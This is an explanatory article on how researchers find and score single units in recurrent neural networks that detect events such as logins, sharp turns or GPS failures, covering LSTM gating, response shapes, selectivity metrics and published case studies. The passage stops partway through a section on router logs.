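# Single neurons that detect events in recurrent networks

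## What does it mean for one unit to detect an event?

A recurrent neural network is a trainable program that reads a series of data one step at a time and carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. Each of those numbers is called a unit, or a "neuron" in many papers. Researchers who record the units while a network runs sometimes find one whose value jumps whenever a particular event occurs in the data, such as a vehicle turning sharply, a user logging in to a server, or a number in a list exceeding every number before it. Such a unit is called an event detector. Event detectors matter to a wider argument about what neural networks learn, because such events are often not labeled in the training data. If the units really do detect events, a network trained only to predict or classify has learned a concept that people also use. Whether the units detect events depends a good deal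 on what "detect" means.

### From a time series to a hidden state

A time series is a sequence of observations in order of time, usually at regular intervals, as Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026) explain in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter. Write x_t for the observation at step t. It may be one number (a temperature) or several (latitude, longitude and speed). The simplest recurrent network turns it into a vector h_t, the hidden state, which holds the values of all the units in a layer:

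h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

The matrix W weights the new observation, the matrix U weights the previous hidden state, and b shifts the total. The function g is usually tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training adjusts W, U and b, and the same values then apply at every step. So a single unit's inputs are the current observation and the previous values of all the units, including its own. Information from earlier observations can reach it only through those previous values.

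In practice simple networks of this kind have trouble learning links between distant steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases the problem with a separate memory vector c_t, the cell state, and with gates that control it:

```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)        forget gate
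o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)        output gate
c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)     candidate
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t             cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each unit has its own three gate values at each step. The candidate is the new content, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the memory. Despite its name, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, with 1 keeping all of it and 0 erasing it. The output gate sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. The memory reaches later layers and the next step's gates only through this hidden state. The first LSTMs had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, report that a later paper added it so that the memory could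 reset itself. A common simplification, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), drops the separate memory and moves h_t part of the way from its old value towards a new candidate.

So "the activation of a unit" is ambiguous. In a simple network or a GRU, it can only sensibly mean an entry of h_t. In an LSTM, it may mean an entry of h_t, an entry of c_t, or the value of a gate, and researchers have recorded all of them. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) plots tanh(c_t) and examines the gates separately, while *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) plots c_t for LSTMs and h_t for GRUs. The choice can determine whether a unit appears active. Suppose a unit's cell state is 3 and its output gate is 0.02. Then tanh(c_t) is about 0.995, close to its maximum of 1, but the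 hidden state is only about 0.02, so anyone recording h_t would consider the unit inactive. Software also influences the choice, since the LSTM layer in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, returns h_t for every step but c_t only for the last.

### Events, conditions and the shape of a response

Time-series researchers use "event" broadly. *SoftED* (2023), a paper on how to score event detection, defines events as significant changes in expected behaviour at a certain time or interval. This includes anomalies, where a value breaks the trend, and change points, where the process behind the data passes from one state to another. For single units, it is more useful to define an event narrowly, as something that happens at a particular time. A login or a sharp turn is an event, but snow on the ground is a lasting condition that starts with a snowfall and ends with a thaw. *A Selective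 Temporal Hamming distance to find patterns* (2025) formally draws the same distinction between a transition, which has a timestamp, and a state, which holds from one timestamp until the next.

A unit whose activation is high all winter may or may not detect snowfall. If every observation includes the depth of the snow, the unit may simply copy that reading, which requires no memory. If the observations give only temperature and precipitation, something in the network must have detected the snowfall and stored the result. The unit's activation could look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the input contained at each step.

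(Events are not always instantaneous either. A turn only becomes a turn once a few GPS points have arrived after the bend, so a turn detector has to be somewhat late, and the researcher has to decide how late still counts.)

An invented example shows the main shapes a response can take. A server log has six steps. The user logs in at step 2, logs in again from a second device at step 4, and signs out of all devices at step 5. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) describes the usual notation for such data, a series that is 1 at the time of each event and 0 otherwise, which for the logins gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Here are four units that all respond to logins, with their cell states step by step:

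| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | – | login | – | login | sign-out | – |
| Brief response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow integrator | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The gates directly produce the response in each row. For the brief response, the forget gate stays at 0, so whatever enters the cell at a login disappears one step later. A unit that marks each new maximum in a list can have this brief response.

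A latch is a unit that turns on at one event and stays on until another, such as a unit that is on between an opening and a closing quotation mark. A gated unit that tracks whether a user is logged in needs three gate settings to do this. At a login, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so a new 1 replaces the old value. At the sign-out, both gates are 0, which clears the value. At every other step, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the value stays the same. Digital electronics has used latches for decades, and *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) shows how a single recurrent neuron can act as one, with inputs that set it, reset it or leave it unchanged.

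The counter keeps its forget gate at 1 and adds 1 at each login. Weiss and colleagues point out that this suits the LSTM's memory, which can grow without limit, and that simple tanh networks and GRUs cannot count indefinitely because their units stay between −1 and 1. Even in an LSTM, the hidden state compresses the count. With the output gate fully open, counts of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995.

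In the slow integrator, each login adds 0.5 and the unit keeps 80 per cent of its previous value at every step. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* that, without new input, a memory with a constant forget gate f takes T = −1/log f steps to fall to about 37 per cent of its value. That is four and a half steps for f = 0.8 and about a hundred for f = 0.99. The shapes therefore lie on a continuum, from a brief response when f is close to 0 to nearly a counter when f is close to 1.

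They also carry different information. The brief response gives the time of each login. The latch shows whether a login has happened since the last sign-out, but it doesn't change at a second login. The counter gives the number of logins, but its level alone doesn't show when they happened. The integrator's level depends on both the number of logins and how recent they were. It is 0.50 just after one login and 0.52 two steps after the second of two, so a later layer could not reliably distinguish those cases using that unit alone. For everything except the brief response, then, the change in the unit marks the event more than its level does.

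### When is a detector like a symbol?

In an ordinary computer program, a programmer might define a variable named "login" that is true when a login occurs and false at all other times, whatever else is happening. Other parts of the program then use that variable. On the strong reading, an event detector is a similar variable that a network has developed without a programmer. A unit is symbol-like in this sense if it responds whenever the event occurs (coverage), responds only then (selectivity), does so regardless of what else is happening (invariance), and has its output used by the rest of the network (use). *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the evidence for representations in brains by four closely similar criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. All four conditions are matters of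 degree, and a unit can meet some well and others badly.

Coverage means that the unit responds to all or nearly all instances of the event. To measure it, a researcher needs a list of every event in a large body of data, made without looking at the unit, and a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Coverage is the share of events at which the unit crosses the threshold, also called the hit rate. Checking only the unit's highest activations does not measure coverage. If a log contains 100 logins and the 20 highest activations all fall on logins, the unit may still have missed the other 80.

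Selectivity means that the unit responds to little besides the event. When the event is rare, a unit can have a low false-alarm rate even though many of its responses fall on other steps. Suppose a log of 10,000 steps contains 100 logins, and the unit is active at 90 of the logins and at 90 other steps. Its false-alarm rate is 90 out of 9,900, under 1 per cent, but its precision, the share of its responses that fall on a login, is only 50 per cent. A claim of selectivity for a rare event therefore needs both measures, with precision calculated over all the unit's responses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes these measures and a single score, informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.89 for this unit). It also uses a much stricter standard that needs no choice of threshold: a unit is localist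 for a category if its lowest value on any member is higher than its highest value on any non-member.

Pohl and colleagues measure nearly the same properties with information theory, but their numbers are not interchangeable with hit rates. Let s be whether the event occurred and r the unit's response. They define sensitivity as I(s; r)/H(s) and specificity as I(s; r)/H(r). The entropy H is how uncertain a variable is, and the mutual information I is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. The login unit has a hit rate of 90 per cent, but its sensitivity by this definition is about 0.64 and its specificity about 0.40.

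Invariance means that the response stays the same when the context of the event changes. Without it, a unit that responds to something that usually accompanies the event can be mistaken for a detector of the event itself. If nearly everyone logs in at nine in the morning, a unit that follows the time of day will score well as a login detector. Pohl and colleagues give the example of apples. Where red apples are ripe and green ones are not, a response to colour can be mistaken for a response to ripeness. Their measure of invariance is 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s), where s is the event, r the response and n the context. It equals 1 when the context explains none of the variation in the response that remains after accounting for whether the event occurred. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the event and its context will still occur together. The evidence has to come from cases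 where one occurs without the other, such as logins at midnight and mornings without logins. If the data contain no such cases, the researcher can construct them.

A network uses a unit's response if its later computation depends on that response. Recordings alone cannot establish this, because two units that both jump at every login can predict the network's output equally well even if only one affects it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a format that later stages could easily read, and whether the system does read it. A probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity out of the units, gives evidence about the information and its format, but testing for use requires an intervention. The researcher can hold the unit at zero or at its mean during a login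 (an ablation) and see whether the network behaves as if there had been none, or push the unit up when nothing has happened and see whether the network behaves as if a login had occurred.

### One unit or many

A network can represent an event with a local code, in which one unit's value is enough to tell whether the event occurred, or with a distributed code, in which this takes the pattern over several units. Let a be 1 for a login and b be 1 for a file transfer. Two units could hold a and b, or they could hold a + b and a − b. In the second case, the next layer can still recover a as half the sum of the two units and b as half their difference, but a researcher looking at either unit alone can't always tell whether a login occurred. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) builds the latch both in a single neuron and in a network where no single neuron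 is responsible for it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the general point that concepts need not line up with neurons to Smolensky in 1986, and add that some neurons are still interpretable.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as logins and disk failures. It can have perfect coverage of logins and still fail on selectivity. Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron is the natural unit of the computation but often not a natural unit for human understanding. A unit may also respond to many unrelated inputs but contribute only one concept to the output on any given occasion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines the neurons of language models by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them.

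One possible explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. Two units can hold three features if each feature is an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. When one feature is present, reading along its own arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, so a threshold picks out the right one. When two are present, reading along each of their arrows gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together, which is often true of events. Researchers disagree about how much trained networks rely on it. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early research.

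## How do researchers find such units?

Researchers usually search single units first, because this requires no second model and a match is easy to check. The search will miss some events if the network stores them as overlapping directions. In *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) reviewed the published searches and found that they share one procedure. A researcher runs the trained network over many samples and records every unit's value at every step. The researcher then looks for a unit whose values follow some pattern in the input, gives the pattern a name such as "login", and measures how closely the unit and the name agree.

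### Recording, naming and scoring

Sellam and colleagues calculate that recording 128 units over a text of 6.2 million characters produces 3.1 gigabytes of data, at four bytes per value. Reading such recordings by eye is slow and unreliable. In their example, an LSTM with 500 units completes queries in the database language SQL. Plots of four units over one query seem to show one unit dipping at every space and another rising at the same places. Sellam and colleagues call these observations guesses because they rest on one short string.

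To test a guess like this, the researcher writes a function that labels every step, 1 where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere, and compares the labels with the unit. The comparison needs data that played no part in the guess, a condition that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, set for any evaluation of this kind. With time series, that means whole series that the researcher has not looked at. Steps drawn at random from the same series won't do, because neighbouring steps are nearly copies of each other. Any setting that the researcher tuned during the search, such as the threshold above which the unit counts as "firing", has to stay fixed on the fresh data. (Even then, 500 units and 100 candidate names make 50,000 pairs, and some will match by chance.)

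Researchers must choose which steps to label as the event. Sellam and colleagues label a pair of parentheses in two ways, either throughout the enclosed text or only at its two ends. The first kind of label suits a latch and the second suits a unit that responds briefly. With the wrong label, a good detector can have a low correlation. Suppose a log of 10,000 steps contains 100 logins, each session lasts 50 steps, and a latch is on exactly while the user is logged in. Its correlation with a label that marks only the login steps is 0.10, although it switches on at every login and at no other time. If the researcher instead correlates the label with the unit's increases from one step to the next, with decreases set to zero, the correlation is 1.

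### What each kind of search can miss

The quickest search needs no labels. The researcher sorts the samples by a unit's highest value and looks for what the top 20 or 50 have in common. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of methods for sequence models, distinguishes this from a variant that generates an artificial input to drive the unit as high as possible. Most of the studies it lists use real inputs, including one on driving styles in GPS traces.

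A list of the inputs that activate a unit most strongly does not show what share of a feature's instances the unit detects. Gale and colleagues found an extreme example in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But the data held 1,241 Monarch images, so the list included only about 5 per cent of them, and the unit's activation was 0 for 72 of the others. A list of the highest values also misses units that signal an event by a drop in activation, as the SQL unit seemed to do at spaces. Recurrent units can have negative activations, so the researcher needs the lowest values too.

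If the event times t_1, …, t_K are known, the researcher can average the unit's trace around them:

A(τ) = (1/K) Σ_k h(t_k + τ)

Here τ might run from 20 steps before the event to 20 steps after it. The curve shows how long after the event the unit responds and whether the response is a short peak or a lasting rise. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses a related quantity for text, each unit's expected response to a given word, and then groups related units and words.

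Averaging can hide differences between events, though. A mean rise of 0.5 could come from a rise of 0.5 at every event or from a rise of 1 at half of them and no change at the rest, and rises at some events can cancel falls at others. The curve also covers only the time around the events, so a unit that fires constantly at other times can still produce a large peak. Researchers can partly guard against this by plotting a second curve around randomly chosen times, and a third around similar-looking events, such as failed logins, gives more protection.

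Correlation between a unit's activation and the labels uses every step, so both misses and false alarms lower it, but it measures only linear relationships. For example, a unit that is 1 at half of the logins, −1 at the other half, and 0 at all other steps has a correlation of 0 with logins, even though any nonzero value means that a login has occurred. Mutual information would find this unit because it measures relationships of any form. However, the researcher has to sort continuous values into bins, estimates from few events tend to be too high, and the result doesn't show whether the unit rises or falls at an event.

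A sparse linear probe searches all the units of a layer together. It estimates the probability of the event at step t as σ(w · h_t + b), and training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty λ Σ_j |w_j|, which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The few units with nonzero weights are the candidates. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) directly limit the number of units the probe can use. If a probe with one unit predicts the event as well as a probe with the whole layer, the network has a local code for the event, at least in the data tested.

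When two units are near copies, the penalty may keep either one, so a unit with a weight of zero may still detect the event. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to ranking units with a probe and then judging the ranking with the same probe, because the score mixes the quality of the probe with that of the ranking. They also show that the information a probe can read differs from the information the model uses.

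A probe's score also needs a baseline. In *From phonemes to images*, a 2016 paper on a GRU that processed speech sounds, probes on the lowest recurrent layer scored 0.88 at predicting which sounds came just before a word boundary. A similar model given only pairs of adjacent sounds, without any input from the network, did about as well, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that the GRU had learned anything about words. Probes tell us more about a recurrent network when they test for information no longer in the input. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin train decoders to recover earlier inputs from the current state, which shows how far back the network's memory reaches.

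### Scores for rare events

Suppose an event fills 100 of 10,000 steps, and a unit is always either on (1) or off (0). It is on at 90 of the event steps and at 198 of the other 9,900. Its recall, another name for the hit rate, is 0.90. A popular measure of how specialised a unit is, the selectivity index, compares its mean during the event with its mean elsewhere:

(μ_event − μ_other) / (μ_event + μ_other) = (0.90 − 0.02) / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 0.96

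That is close to the maximum of 1. But the unit is on at 288 steps, and only 90 of them occur during the event, so its precision is 0.31.

The index is high because it compares two averages, regardless of how many steps went into each. The table compares this unit with one that has the same hit and false-alarm rates but detects an event that fills half of the steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of steps where the event occurs and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens.

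| Score | Event fills 100 steps | Event fills 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Selectivity index | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| IoU | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The index is the same in both columns. Accuracy, the share of steps at which the unit and the label agree, is higher for the much less reliable signal. A unit that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.99 in the first column.

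*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted the index from neuroscience to measure how strongly units in image networks prefer one class. The paper acknowledges that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low, and it repeats its analyses with mutual information. A high score can also mislead. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives the example of a unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and nothing else. Its index would be 1 even if the data held 1,000 pictures of cats and the unit didn't respond to the other 990.

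The index is also a problem for recurrent units, because it stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. That is true of many image networks but not of tanh units or LSTM hidden states. A unit with a mean activation of 0.5 during the event and −0.4 elsewhere has an index of 9. Adding 1 to every activation removes the negative values, but it would also lower the index of the unit in the earlier example from 0.96 to 0.30, even though its activations would carry the same information.

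Oikarinen and colleagues looked for scores that avoid such failures. They tested 18 measures, found in current use or in statistics textbooks, by altering the labels of a concept that fitted a unit well. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, and in the other they added as many false positive labels as there were true ones. A sound measure should fall in both tests, but only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Most of the failures involved rare concepts.

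The plain difference of the two means was among the 18, and it failed when labels were missing. The selectivity index was not among them, but it has the same weakness. If half of the event labels in the example disappear, the index drops only from 0.957 to 0.947, while the correlation drops from 0.52 to 0.37. So a researcher who named the unit "logins from a phone" when it responded to all logins would hardly notice the mistake from the index.

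(Anyone comparing these results with other work should check the definitions. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction, so they call "recall" what the table calls precision, and the reverse.)

Researchers also tested the measures on units whose correct descriptions they knew, such as the output units of image classifiers. Correlation was best at separating correct descriptions from incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they calculated it from a mixture of top-activating and random samples, a common way to save effort, the score fell to 0.66. The models in these tests processed images or text, but rare events affect the calculation in the same way when the data is a server log.

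### Late responses and tolerance windows

All of these scores compare the unit with the label at the same step, so a late detector's score depends on how long events last. If each event lasts a single step, an otherwise perfect detector that is one step late has a recall of 0. If the 100 event steps are instead 20 events of five steps each, the same detector has a recall and precision of 0.80.

If a unit fires late, researchers can shift its trace back by its usual delay before scoring it. They should choose the shift on the search data, since trying twenty shifts on the fresh data and keeping the best would give every unit twenty chances to score well by luck. They can also use a tolerance window, which counts a firing as a hit if it falls within a few steps of an event. This suits delays that vary, but it also makes chance hits more likely. A unit that fires at random on 2 per cent of steps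 hits 2 per cent of one-step events when the timing has to be exact, about 10 per cent with a window of two steps on either side, and about 35 per cent with ten.

In *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Chung and Lee (2017) trained LSTMs and GRUs to reproduce speech recordings, without labels, and noticed that the gates changed abruptly where one speech sound (a phoneme) gave way to the next. They counted a change as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of a real boundary. By this measure, even a dummy detector that marked a boundary every 40 milliseconds, regardless of the audio, had a recall of 99.99 per cent, a precision of 55 per cent and an F1 of 71 per cent.

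They therefore switched to the R-value, a score that penalises surplus boundaries. With H for recall, P for precision and S = H/P − 1 for the surplus, it is

R = 1 − ½ ( √((1 − H)² + S²) + |H − 1 − S| / √2 )

and it gives the dummy 31 per cent. The GRU's update gate, which sets how far the state moves towards its new value, reached 83 per cent and the LSTM's forget gate 79 per cent. The LSTM's output gate got 62 per cent, the same as a dummy that ticked every 80 milliseconds, so without that comparison 62 would have looked like a modest success. These signals are averages over all the units in a layer, and Wang and colleagues report the best threshold for each, so the results say more about scoring than about single units.

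A window that extends to both sides of the event can also pick up units that fire before it. A unit that fires before a login can't be responding to the login. It may be responding to the password prompt, or predicting the login from what usually leads up to one. A window that opens at the event and closes some steps later is safer for finding detectors.

### Testing cells with artificial signals

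Many time series come with no list of events. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), Hasani, Amini and colleagues use a method that doesn't need one. They borrow it from engineering, where a standard way to study an unknown device is to feed it simple signals and measure the output. They take one cell at a time from a trained LSTM, keep only its own input and recurrent weights, and feed it two inputs: a sine wave and a step that changes from 0 to 1 halfway through the test.

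The step input gives the output change, which is the cell's final value minus its starting value, and the settling time, which is how long the output takes to come close to its final value (within a 90 per cent window). A memory with a constant forget gate of 0.8 needs 11 time steps to get 90 per cent of the way to its final value. The sine wave gives the amplitude of the output's swing and the correlation, which is positive if the output rises and falls with the input and negative if it does the opposite. The correlation here is a plain sum of products, so it isn't confined to the range from −1 to 1 and depends on the size of the swing.

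Hasani and colleagues took a 64-cell network that read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, sorted its cells by settling time, and showed it a 6. The cells with short settling times reacted almost at once and the others reacted later, so the artificial test predicted something about behaviour on real input. They then compared 128-cell networks trained on four datasets. The average settling time was between 5.6 and 8.0 steps in all four, and settling times varied most in the network that classified parts of proteins. When they removed cells one at a time, cells with large amplitudes mattered more in the networks for digits and for carbon dioxide levels, but in the protein network it made little difference which cell they removed.

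The method measures how fast and how strongly a cell responds, but it can't identify the event that the cell detects. It tests each cell without its connections to the others, so it wouldn't show that a cell responds to a login only because another cell has stored a failed password. It can also miss a cell that jumps when the step arrives and then returns to its old value. Such a cell has detected the step, but it ranks among the weakest because its output change is zero. Hasani and colleagues accept that simple test signals cannot cover everything an LSTM can do.

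### Clustering the inputs that activate a unit

Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, derive the patterns from the data. Their networks are convolutional, so each channel applies the same small filter along the whole series. For each channel, they set a threshold that its values exceed 5 per cent of the time, and extract the stretch of input that produced each value above it. A self-organizing map, a clustering method that places similar items near each other on a grid, then sorts the stretches from each layer into 64 groups. The average of a group gives its typical shape, and the variance at each point shows how much its members differ from that shape.

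In motion-sensor recordings of hand gestures, one channel responded mostly to a W-shaped movement common in one class of gesture. In deeper networks, Cho and colleagues found that the lower layers responded to rapid changes and the higher layers to slower trends. To check that they had picked out the right stretches of input, they disturbed only the rest. With random noise, the channels' activations changed 10 to 12 per cent less than when they protected nothing, and about 5 per cent less than when they protected the points that a rival method rated as important. When they replaced the unprotected input with zeros instead, the advantage over the rival method almost disappeared at high levels of disturbance.

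The fixed 5 per cent is awkward for rare events. If an event fills 1 per cent of the steps, at least four fifths of the values above the threshold must come from other steps, even for a perfect detector. The clustering may still put the event in its own group, but someone has to recognise it. If an event fills 20 per cent of the steps, the method collects at most a quarter of those steps.

Cho and colleagues chose convolutional networks partly because they considered the recursive structure of recurrent networks too complicated for this analysis. A value in a convolutional network depends on a known length of input, whereas a recurrent unit's value can depend on everything since the start of the series. To apply the method to a recurrent unit, a researcher would have to decide how many steps of input to extract before each high value. One way to check that choice would be to feed the network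 only those steps and see whether the unit still reaches the same value.

### Matching patterns of active units

Researchers can start from one example that interests them, using *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), an interactive tool that plots all the units of a recurrent layer over a text or another sequence. The user marks a stretch of the sequence and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the units that stay above the threshold for the whole stretch. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold one step before or after. This last option is useful for finding event detectors because it removes units that were already on.

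The tool then searches the rest of the data for stretches with a similar set of active units. It ranks them by how many of the selected units are active throughout, breaks ties in favor of stretches with fewer additional active units, and displays the top 50. If the matches share an obvious property, the user has a candidate name.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested parentheses, where they knew the correct matches. They selected the start of a fourth level of nesting, and the matches were other passages at the fourth level. In a network with 650 units per layer trained on newspaper text, they selected "a very marked improvement", and the matches were other noun phrases. They treat such matches as clues for further analysis, so they then used a separate analysis, outside the tool, to check every labelled phrase and found that the patterns of active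 units separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

Most of these matches involve sets of units. In text and biological data, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They did find such units in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, which are very repetitive. These units acted as latches, switching on at the start of a familiar chord progression and staying on until it resolved.

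LSTMVis has some of the same limitations as lists of top-activating samples. The 50 best matches leave out occurrences of the pattern that failed to match, and a unit that signals by dropping below the threshold is never selected. Someone must also notice a promising example before searching. Strobelt and colleagues say the plots become hard to read with more than 500 units.

### Tracing information from input to output

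A unit can follow an event closely and still have no part in the network's answer. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, search for units that carry information from the input through to the output. They extend a measure that Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, developed for networks without recurrence. Divide the units into a set Y_R and the remainder Y_0. The relayed information is

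I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

which is the information that the input class, the network's answer and the units in Y_R have in common and that the units in Y_0 lack.

With 12 units there are 4,096 ways to choose Y_R, and the number doubles with each additional unit. To avoid testing them all, Hintze and colleagues start with every unit in Y_R, try moving each one to Y_0, and keep the move that loses the least relayed information. They repeat this until one unit remains, which takes 77 trials for 12 units and ranks the units by importance. The ranking isn't guaranteed to be the best possible, but it was close in earlier tests on networks without recurrence.

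Hintze and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 recurrent units, on two tasks. In one, the network had to remember three separate binary signals. In the other, it watched a block move past and later reported the block's size, direction and brightness. Both tasks included a delay of one to five empty steps before the answer. The researchers kept only networks that reached 98 per cent accuracy, 20 for each condition. When they zeroed the units they had identified for one item, the network's memory of that item was damaged more than its memory of the others.

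Most items were spread over several units, and many units carried information about more than one item. However, even a perfect detector can score zero on the measure if another unit holds an identical copy of its signal, because neither unit relays anything that isn't also in the other. Hintze and colleagues apply the measure to two simple tasks, only after all the information has arrived, and they expect that very large networks could be a problem.

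They presented the three binary signals at steps 4, 7 and 10 and repeated the measurement at every later step. In the GRUs and LSTMs, the information about each signal settled into particular units within about three steps and stayed there. In simple recurrent networks trained to answer after a fixed delay, it moved from unit to unit at each step. When the delay varied during training, the information mostly stayed in the same units in these networks too. A search that gives each unit one score for the whole recording could therefore find no good detector in a network where the information keeps moving, even though some of its units hold the signal at every step.

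## Which units have been found in measured data?

Researchers have mostly come across event detectors in networks they built for practical purposes, such as pricing car insurance or forecasting floods. In several of the papers, the search for such units takes up only a few paragraphs after the main results, so the evidence is uneven. Some researchers show a few examples for two or three units, while others compare units or whole layers with a record of what happened at every step.

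### Turns, fast roads and GPS failures

Dong, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Driving Styles with Deep Learning*, trained several networks to identify drivers from GPS traces. They used a public dataset of 200 trips for each of 2,736 drivers, which records the car's position every second. Raw positions did not work as input, so they cut the trips into segments of 256 seconds, divided each segment into 128 overlapping frames of about four seconds, and described each frame by 35 numbers. These are seven statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each of five quantities: speed, acceleration, the change in each, and the rate of turning.

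Dong and colleagues' most accurate network had two recurrent layers of 100 units each. It picked the right driver out of 1,000 for 27.5 per cent of the test segments and, after combining the segments of each trip, for 40.5 per cent of the trips. Guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. For each unit in the second recurrent layer, they then found the five training segments that activated it most, and they published the results for three of the 100 units. The segments for one unit contain many sharp turns, at which the car slows down. Those for another show steady, fast driving along straight roads. In the segments for the third, the car's position jumps by a huge distance, probably because the GPS failed.

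The training labels identified only the drivers, not turns or GPS failures. But the inputs included the rate of turning in every frame, so a unit could respond to sharp turns using just a few of the 35 numbers. A response to turning combined with slowing down would be more interesting. Most drivers brake for a hard turn, so the five segments can't show whether the unit responds only when both occur. A researcher would have to check its response to hard turns taken at speed.

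Five segments are also a tiny sample. In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues got 35,000 training segments from 8,000 trips. At that rate, the 1,000 drivers' 160,000 training trips would give about 700,000 segments. The paper gives no figures on how the unit responded to the other sharp turns among them, and it doesn't describe the other 97 units. Dong and colleagues call the three units "selected", so these are probably among the clearest.

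The timing of the responses is also unknown, because the second recurrent layer passes on only one vector per segment, which leaves each unit with a single value for more than four minutes of driving. The network consists of simple recurrent units with a function g that turns negative totals into zero. Before training, the matrix U, which weights the previous hidden state, is the identity matrix or a scaled version of it, so each unit starts out by adding new input to its own previous value. If the unit for sharp turns kept this behaviour, it would measure how much sharp turning a segment contains, like the counter or the slow integrator in the login example. This fits its top segments, which are described as containing many frames with fast turning. The unit for straight roads tracks a lasting condition. Of the three, the GPS jump is most clearly an event, although its enormous speeds and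 accelerations could make such segments rank at the top for almost any unit.

### Logins in router logs

In *Automating Network Error Detection using Long-Short Term Memory Networks* (2018), Nadeem, Nigam and colleagues studied log messages from the routers of Comcast, an American internet provider. They first grouped the messages by the words in them, but only six of the 30 groups looked even slightly useful, and one of them mixed failures of cooling fans with connection errors. They then trained an LSTM to predict the next message from the previous fifteen. Their data held 347,264 messages, of which 1,288 were distinct, and the network correctly predicted 73 per cent of the messages in the validation data.

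The network received each message as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that message. These vectors contained no information about wording, so the vectors for "login attempt" and "accepted password" were as different as those for any other two messages.

To find specialised units, Nadeem and colleagues removed the output layer, recorded the units of the last remaining layer, and assigned each message to whichever unit it activated most:

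unit(m) = argmax_j h_j(m)

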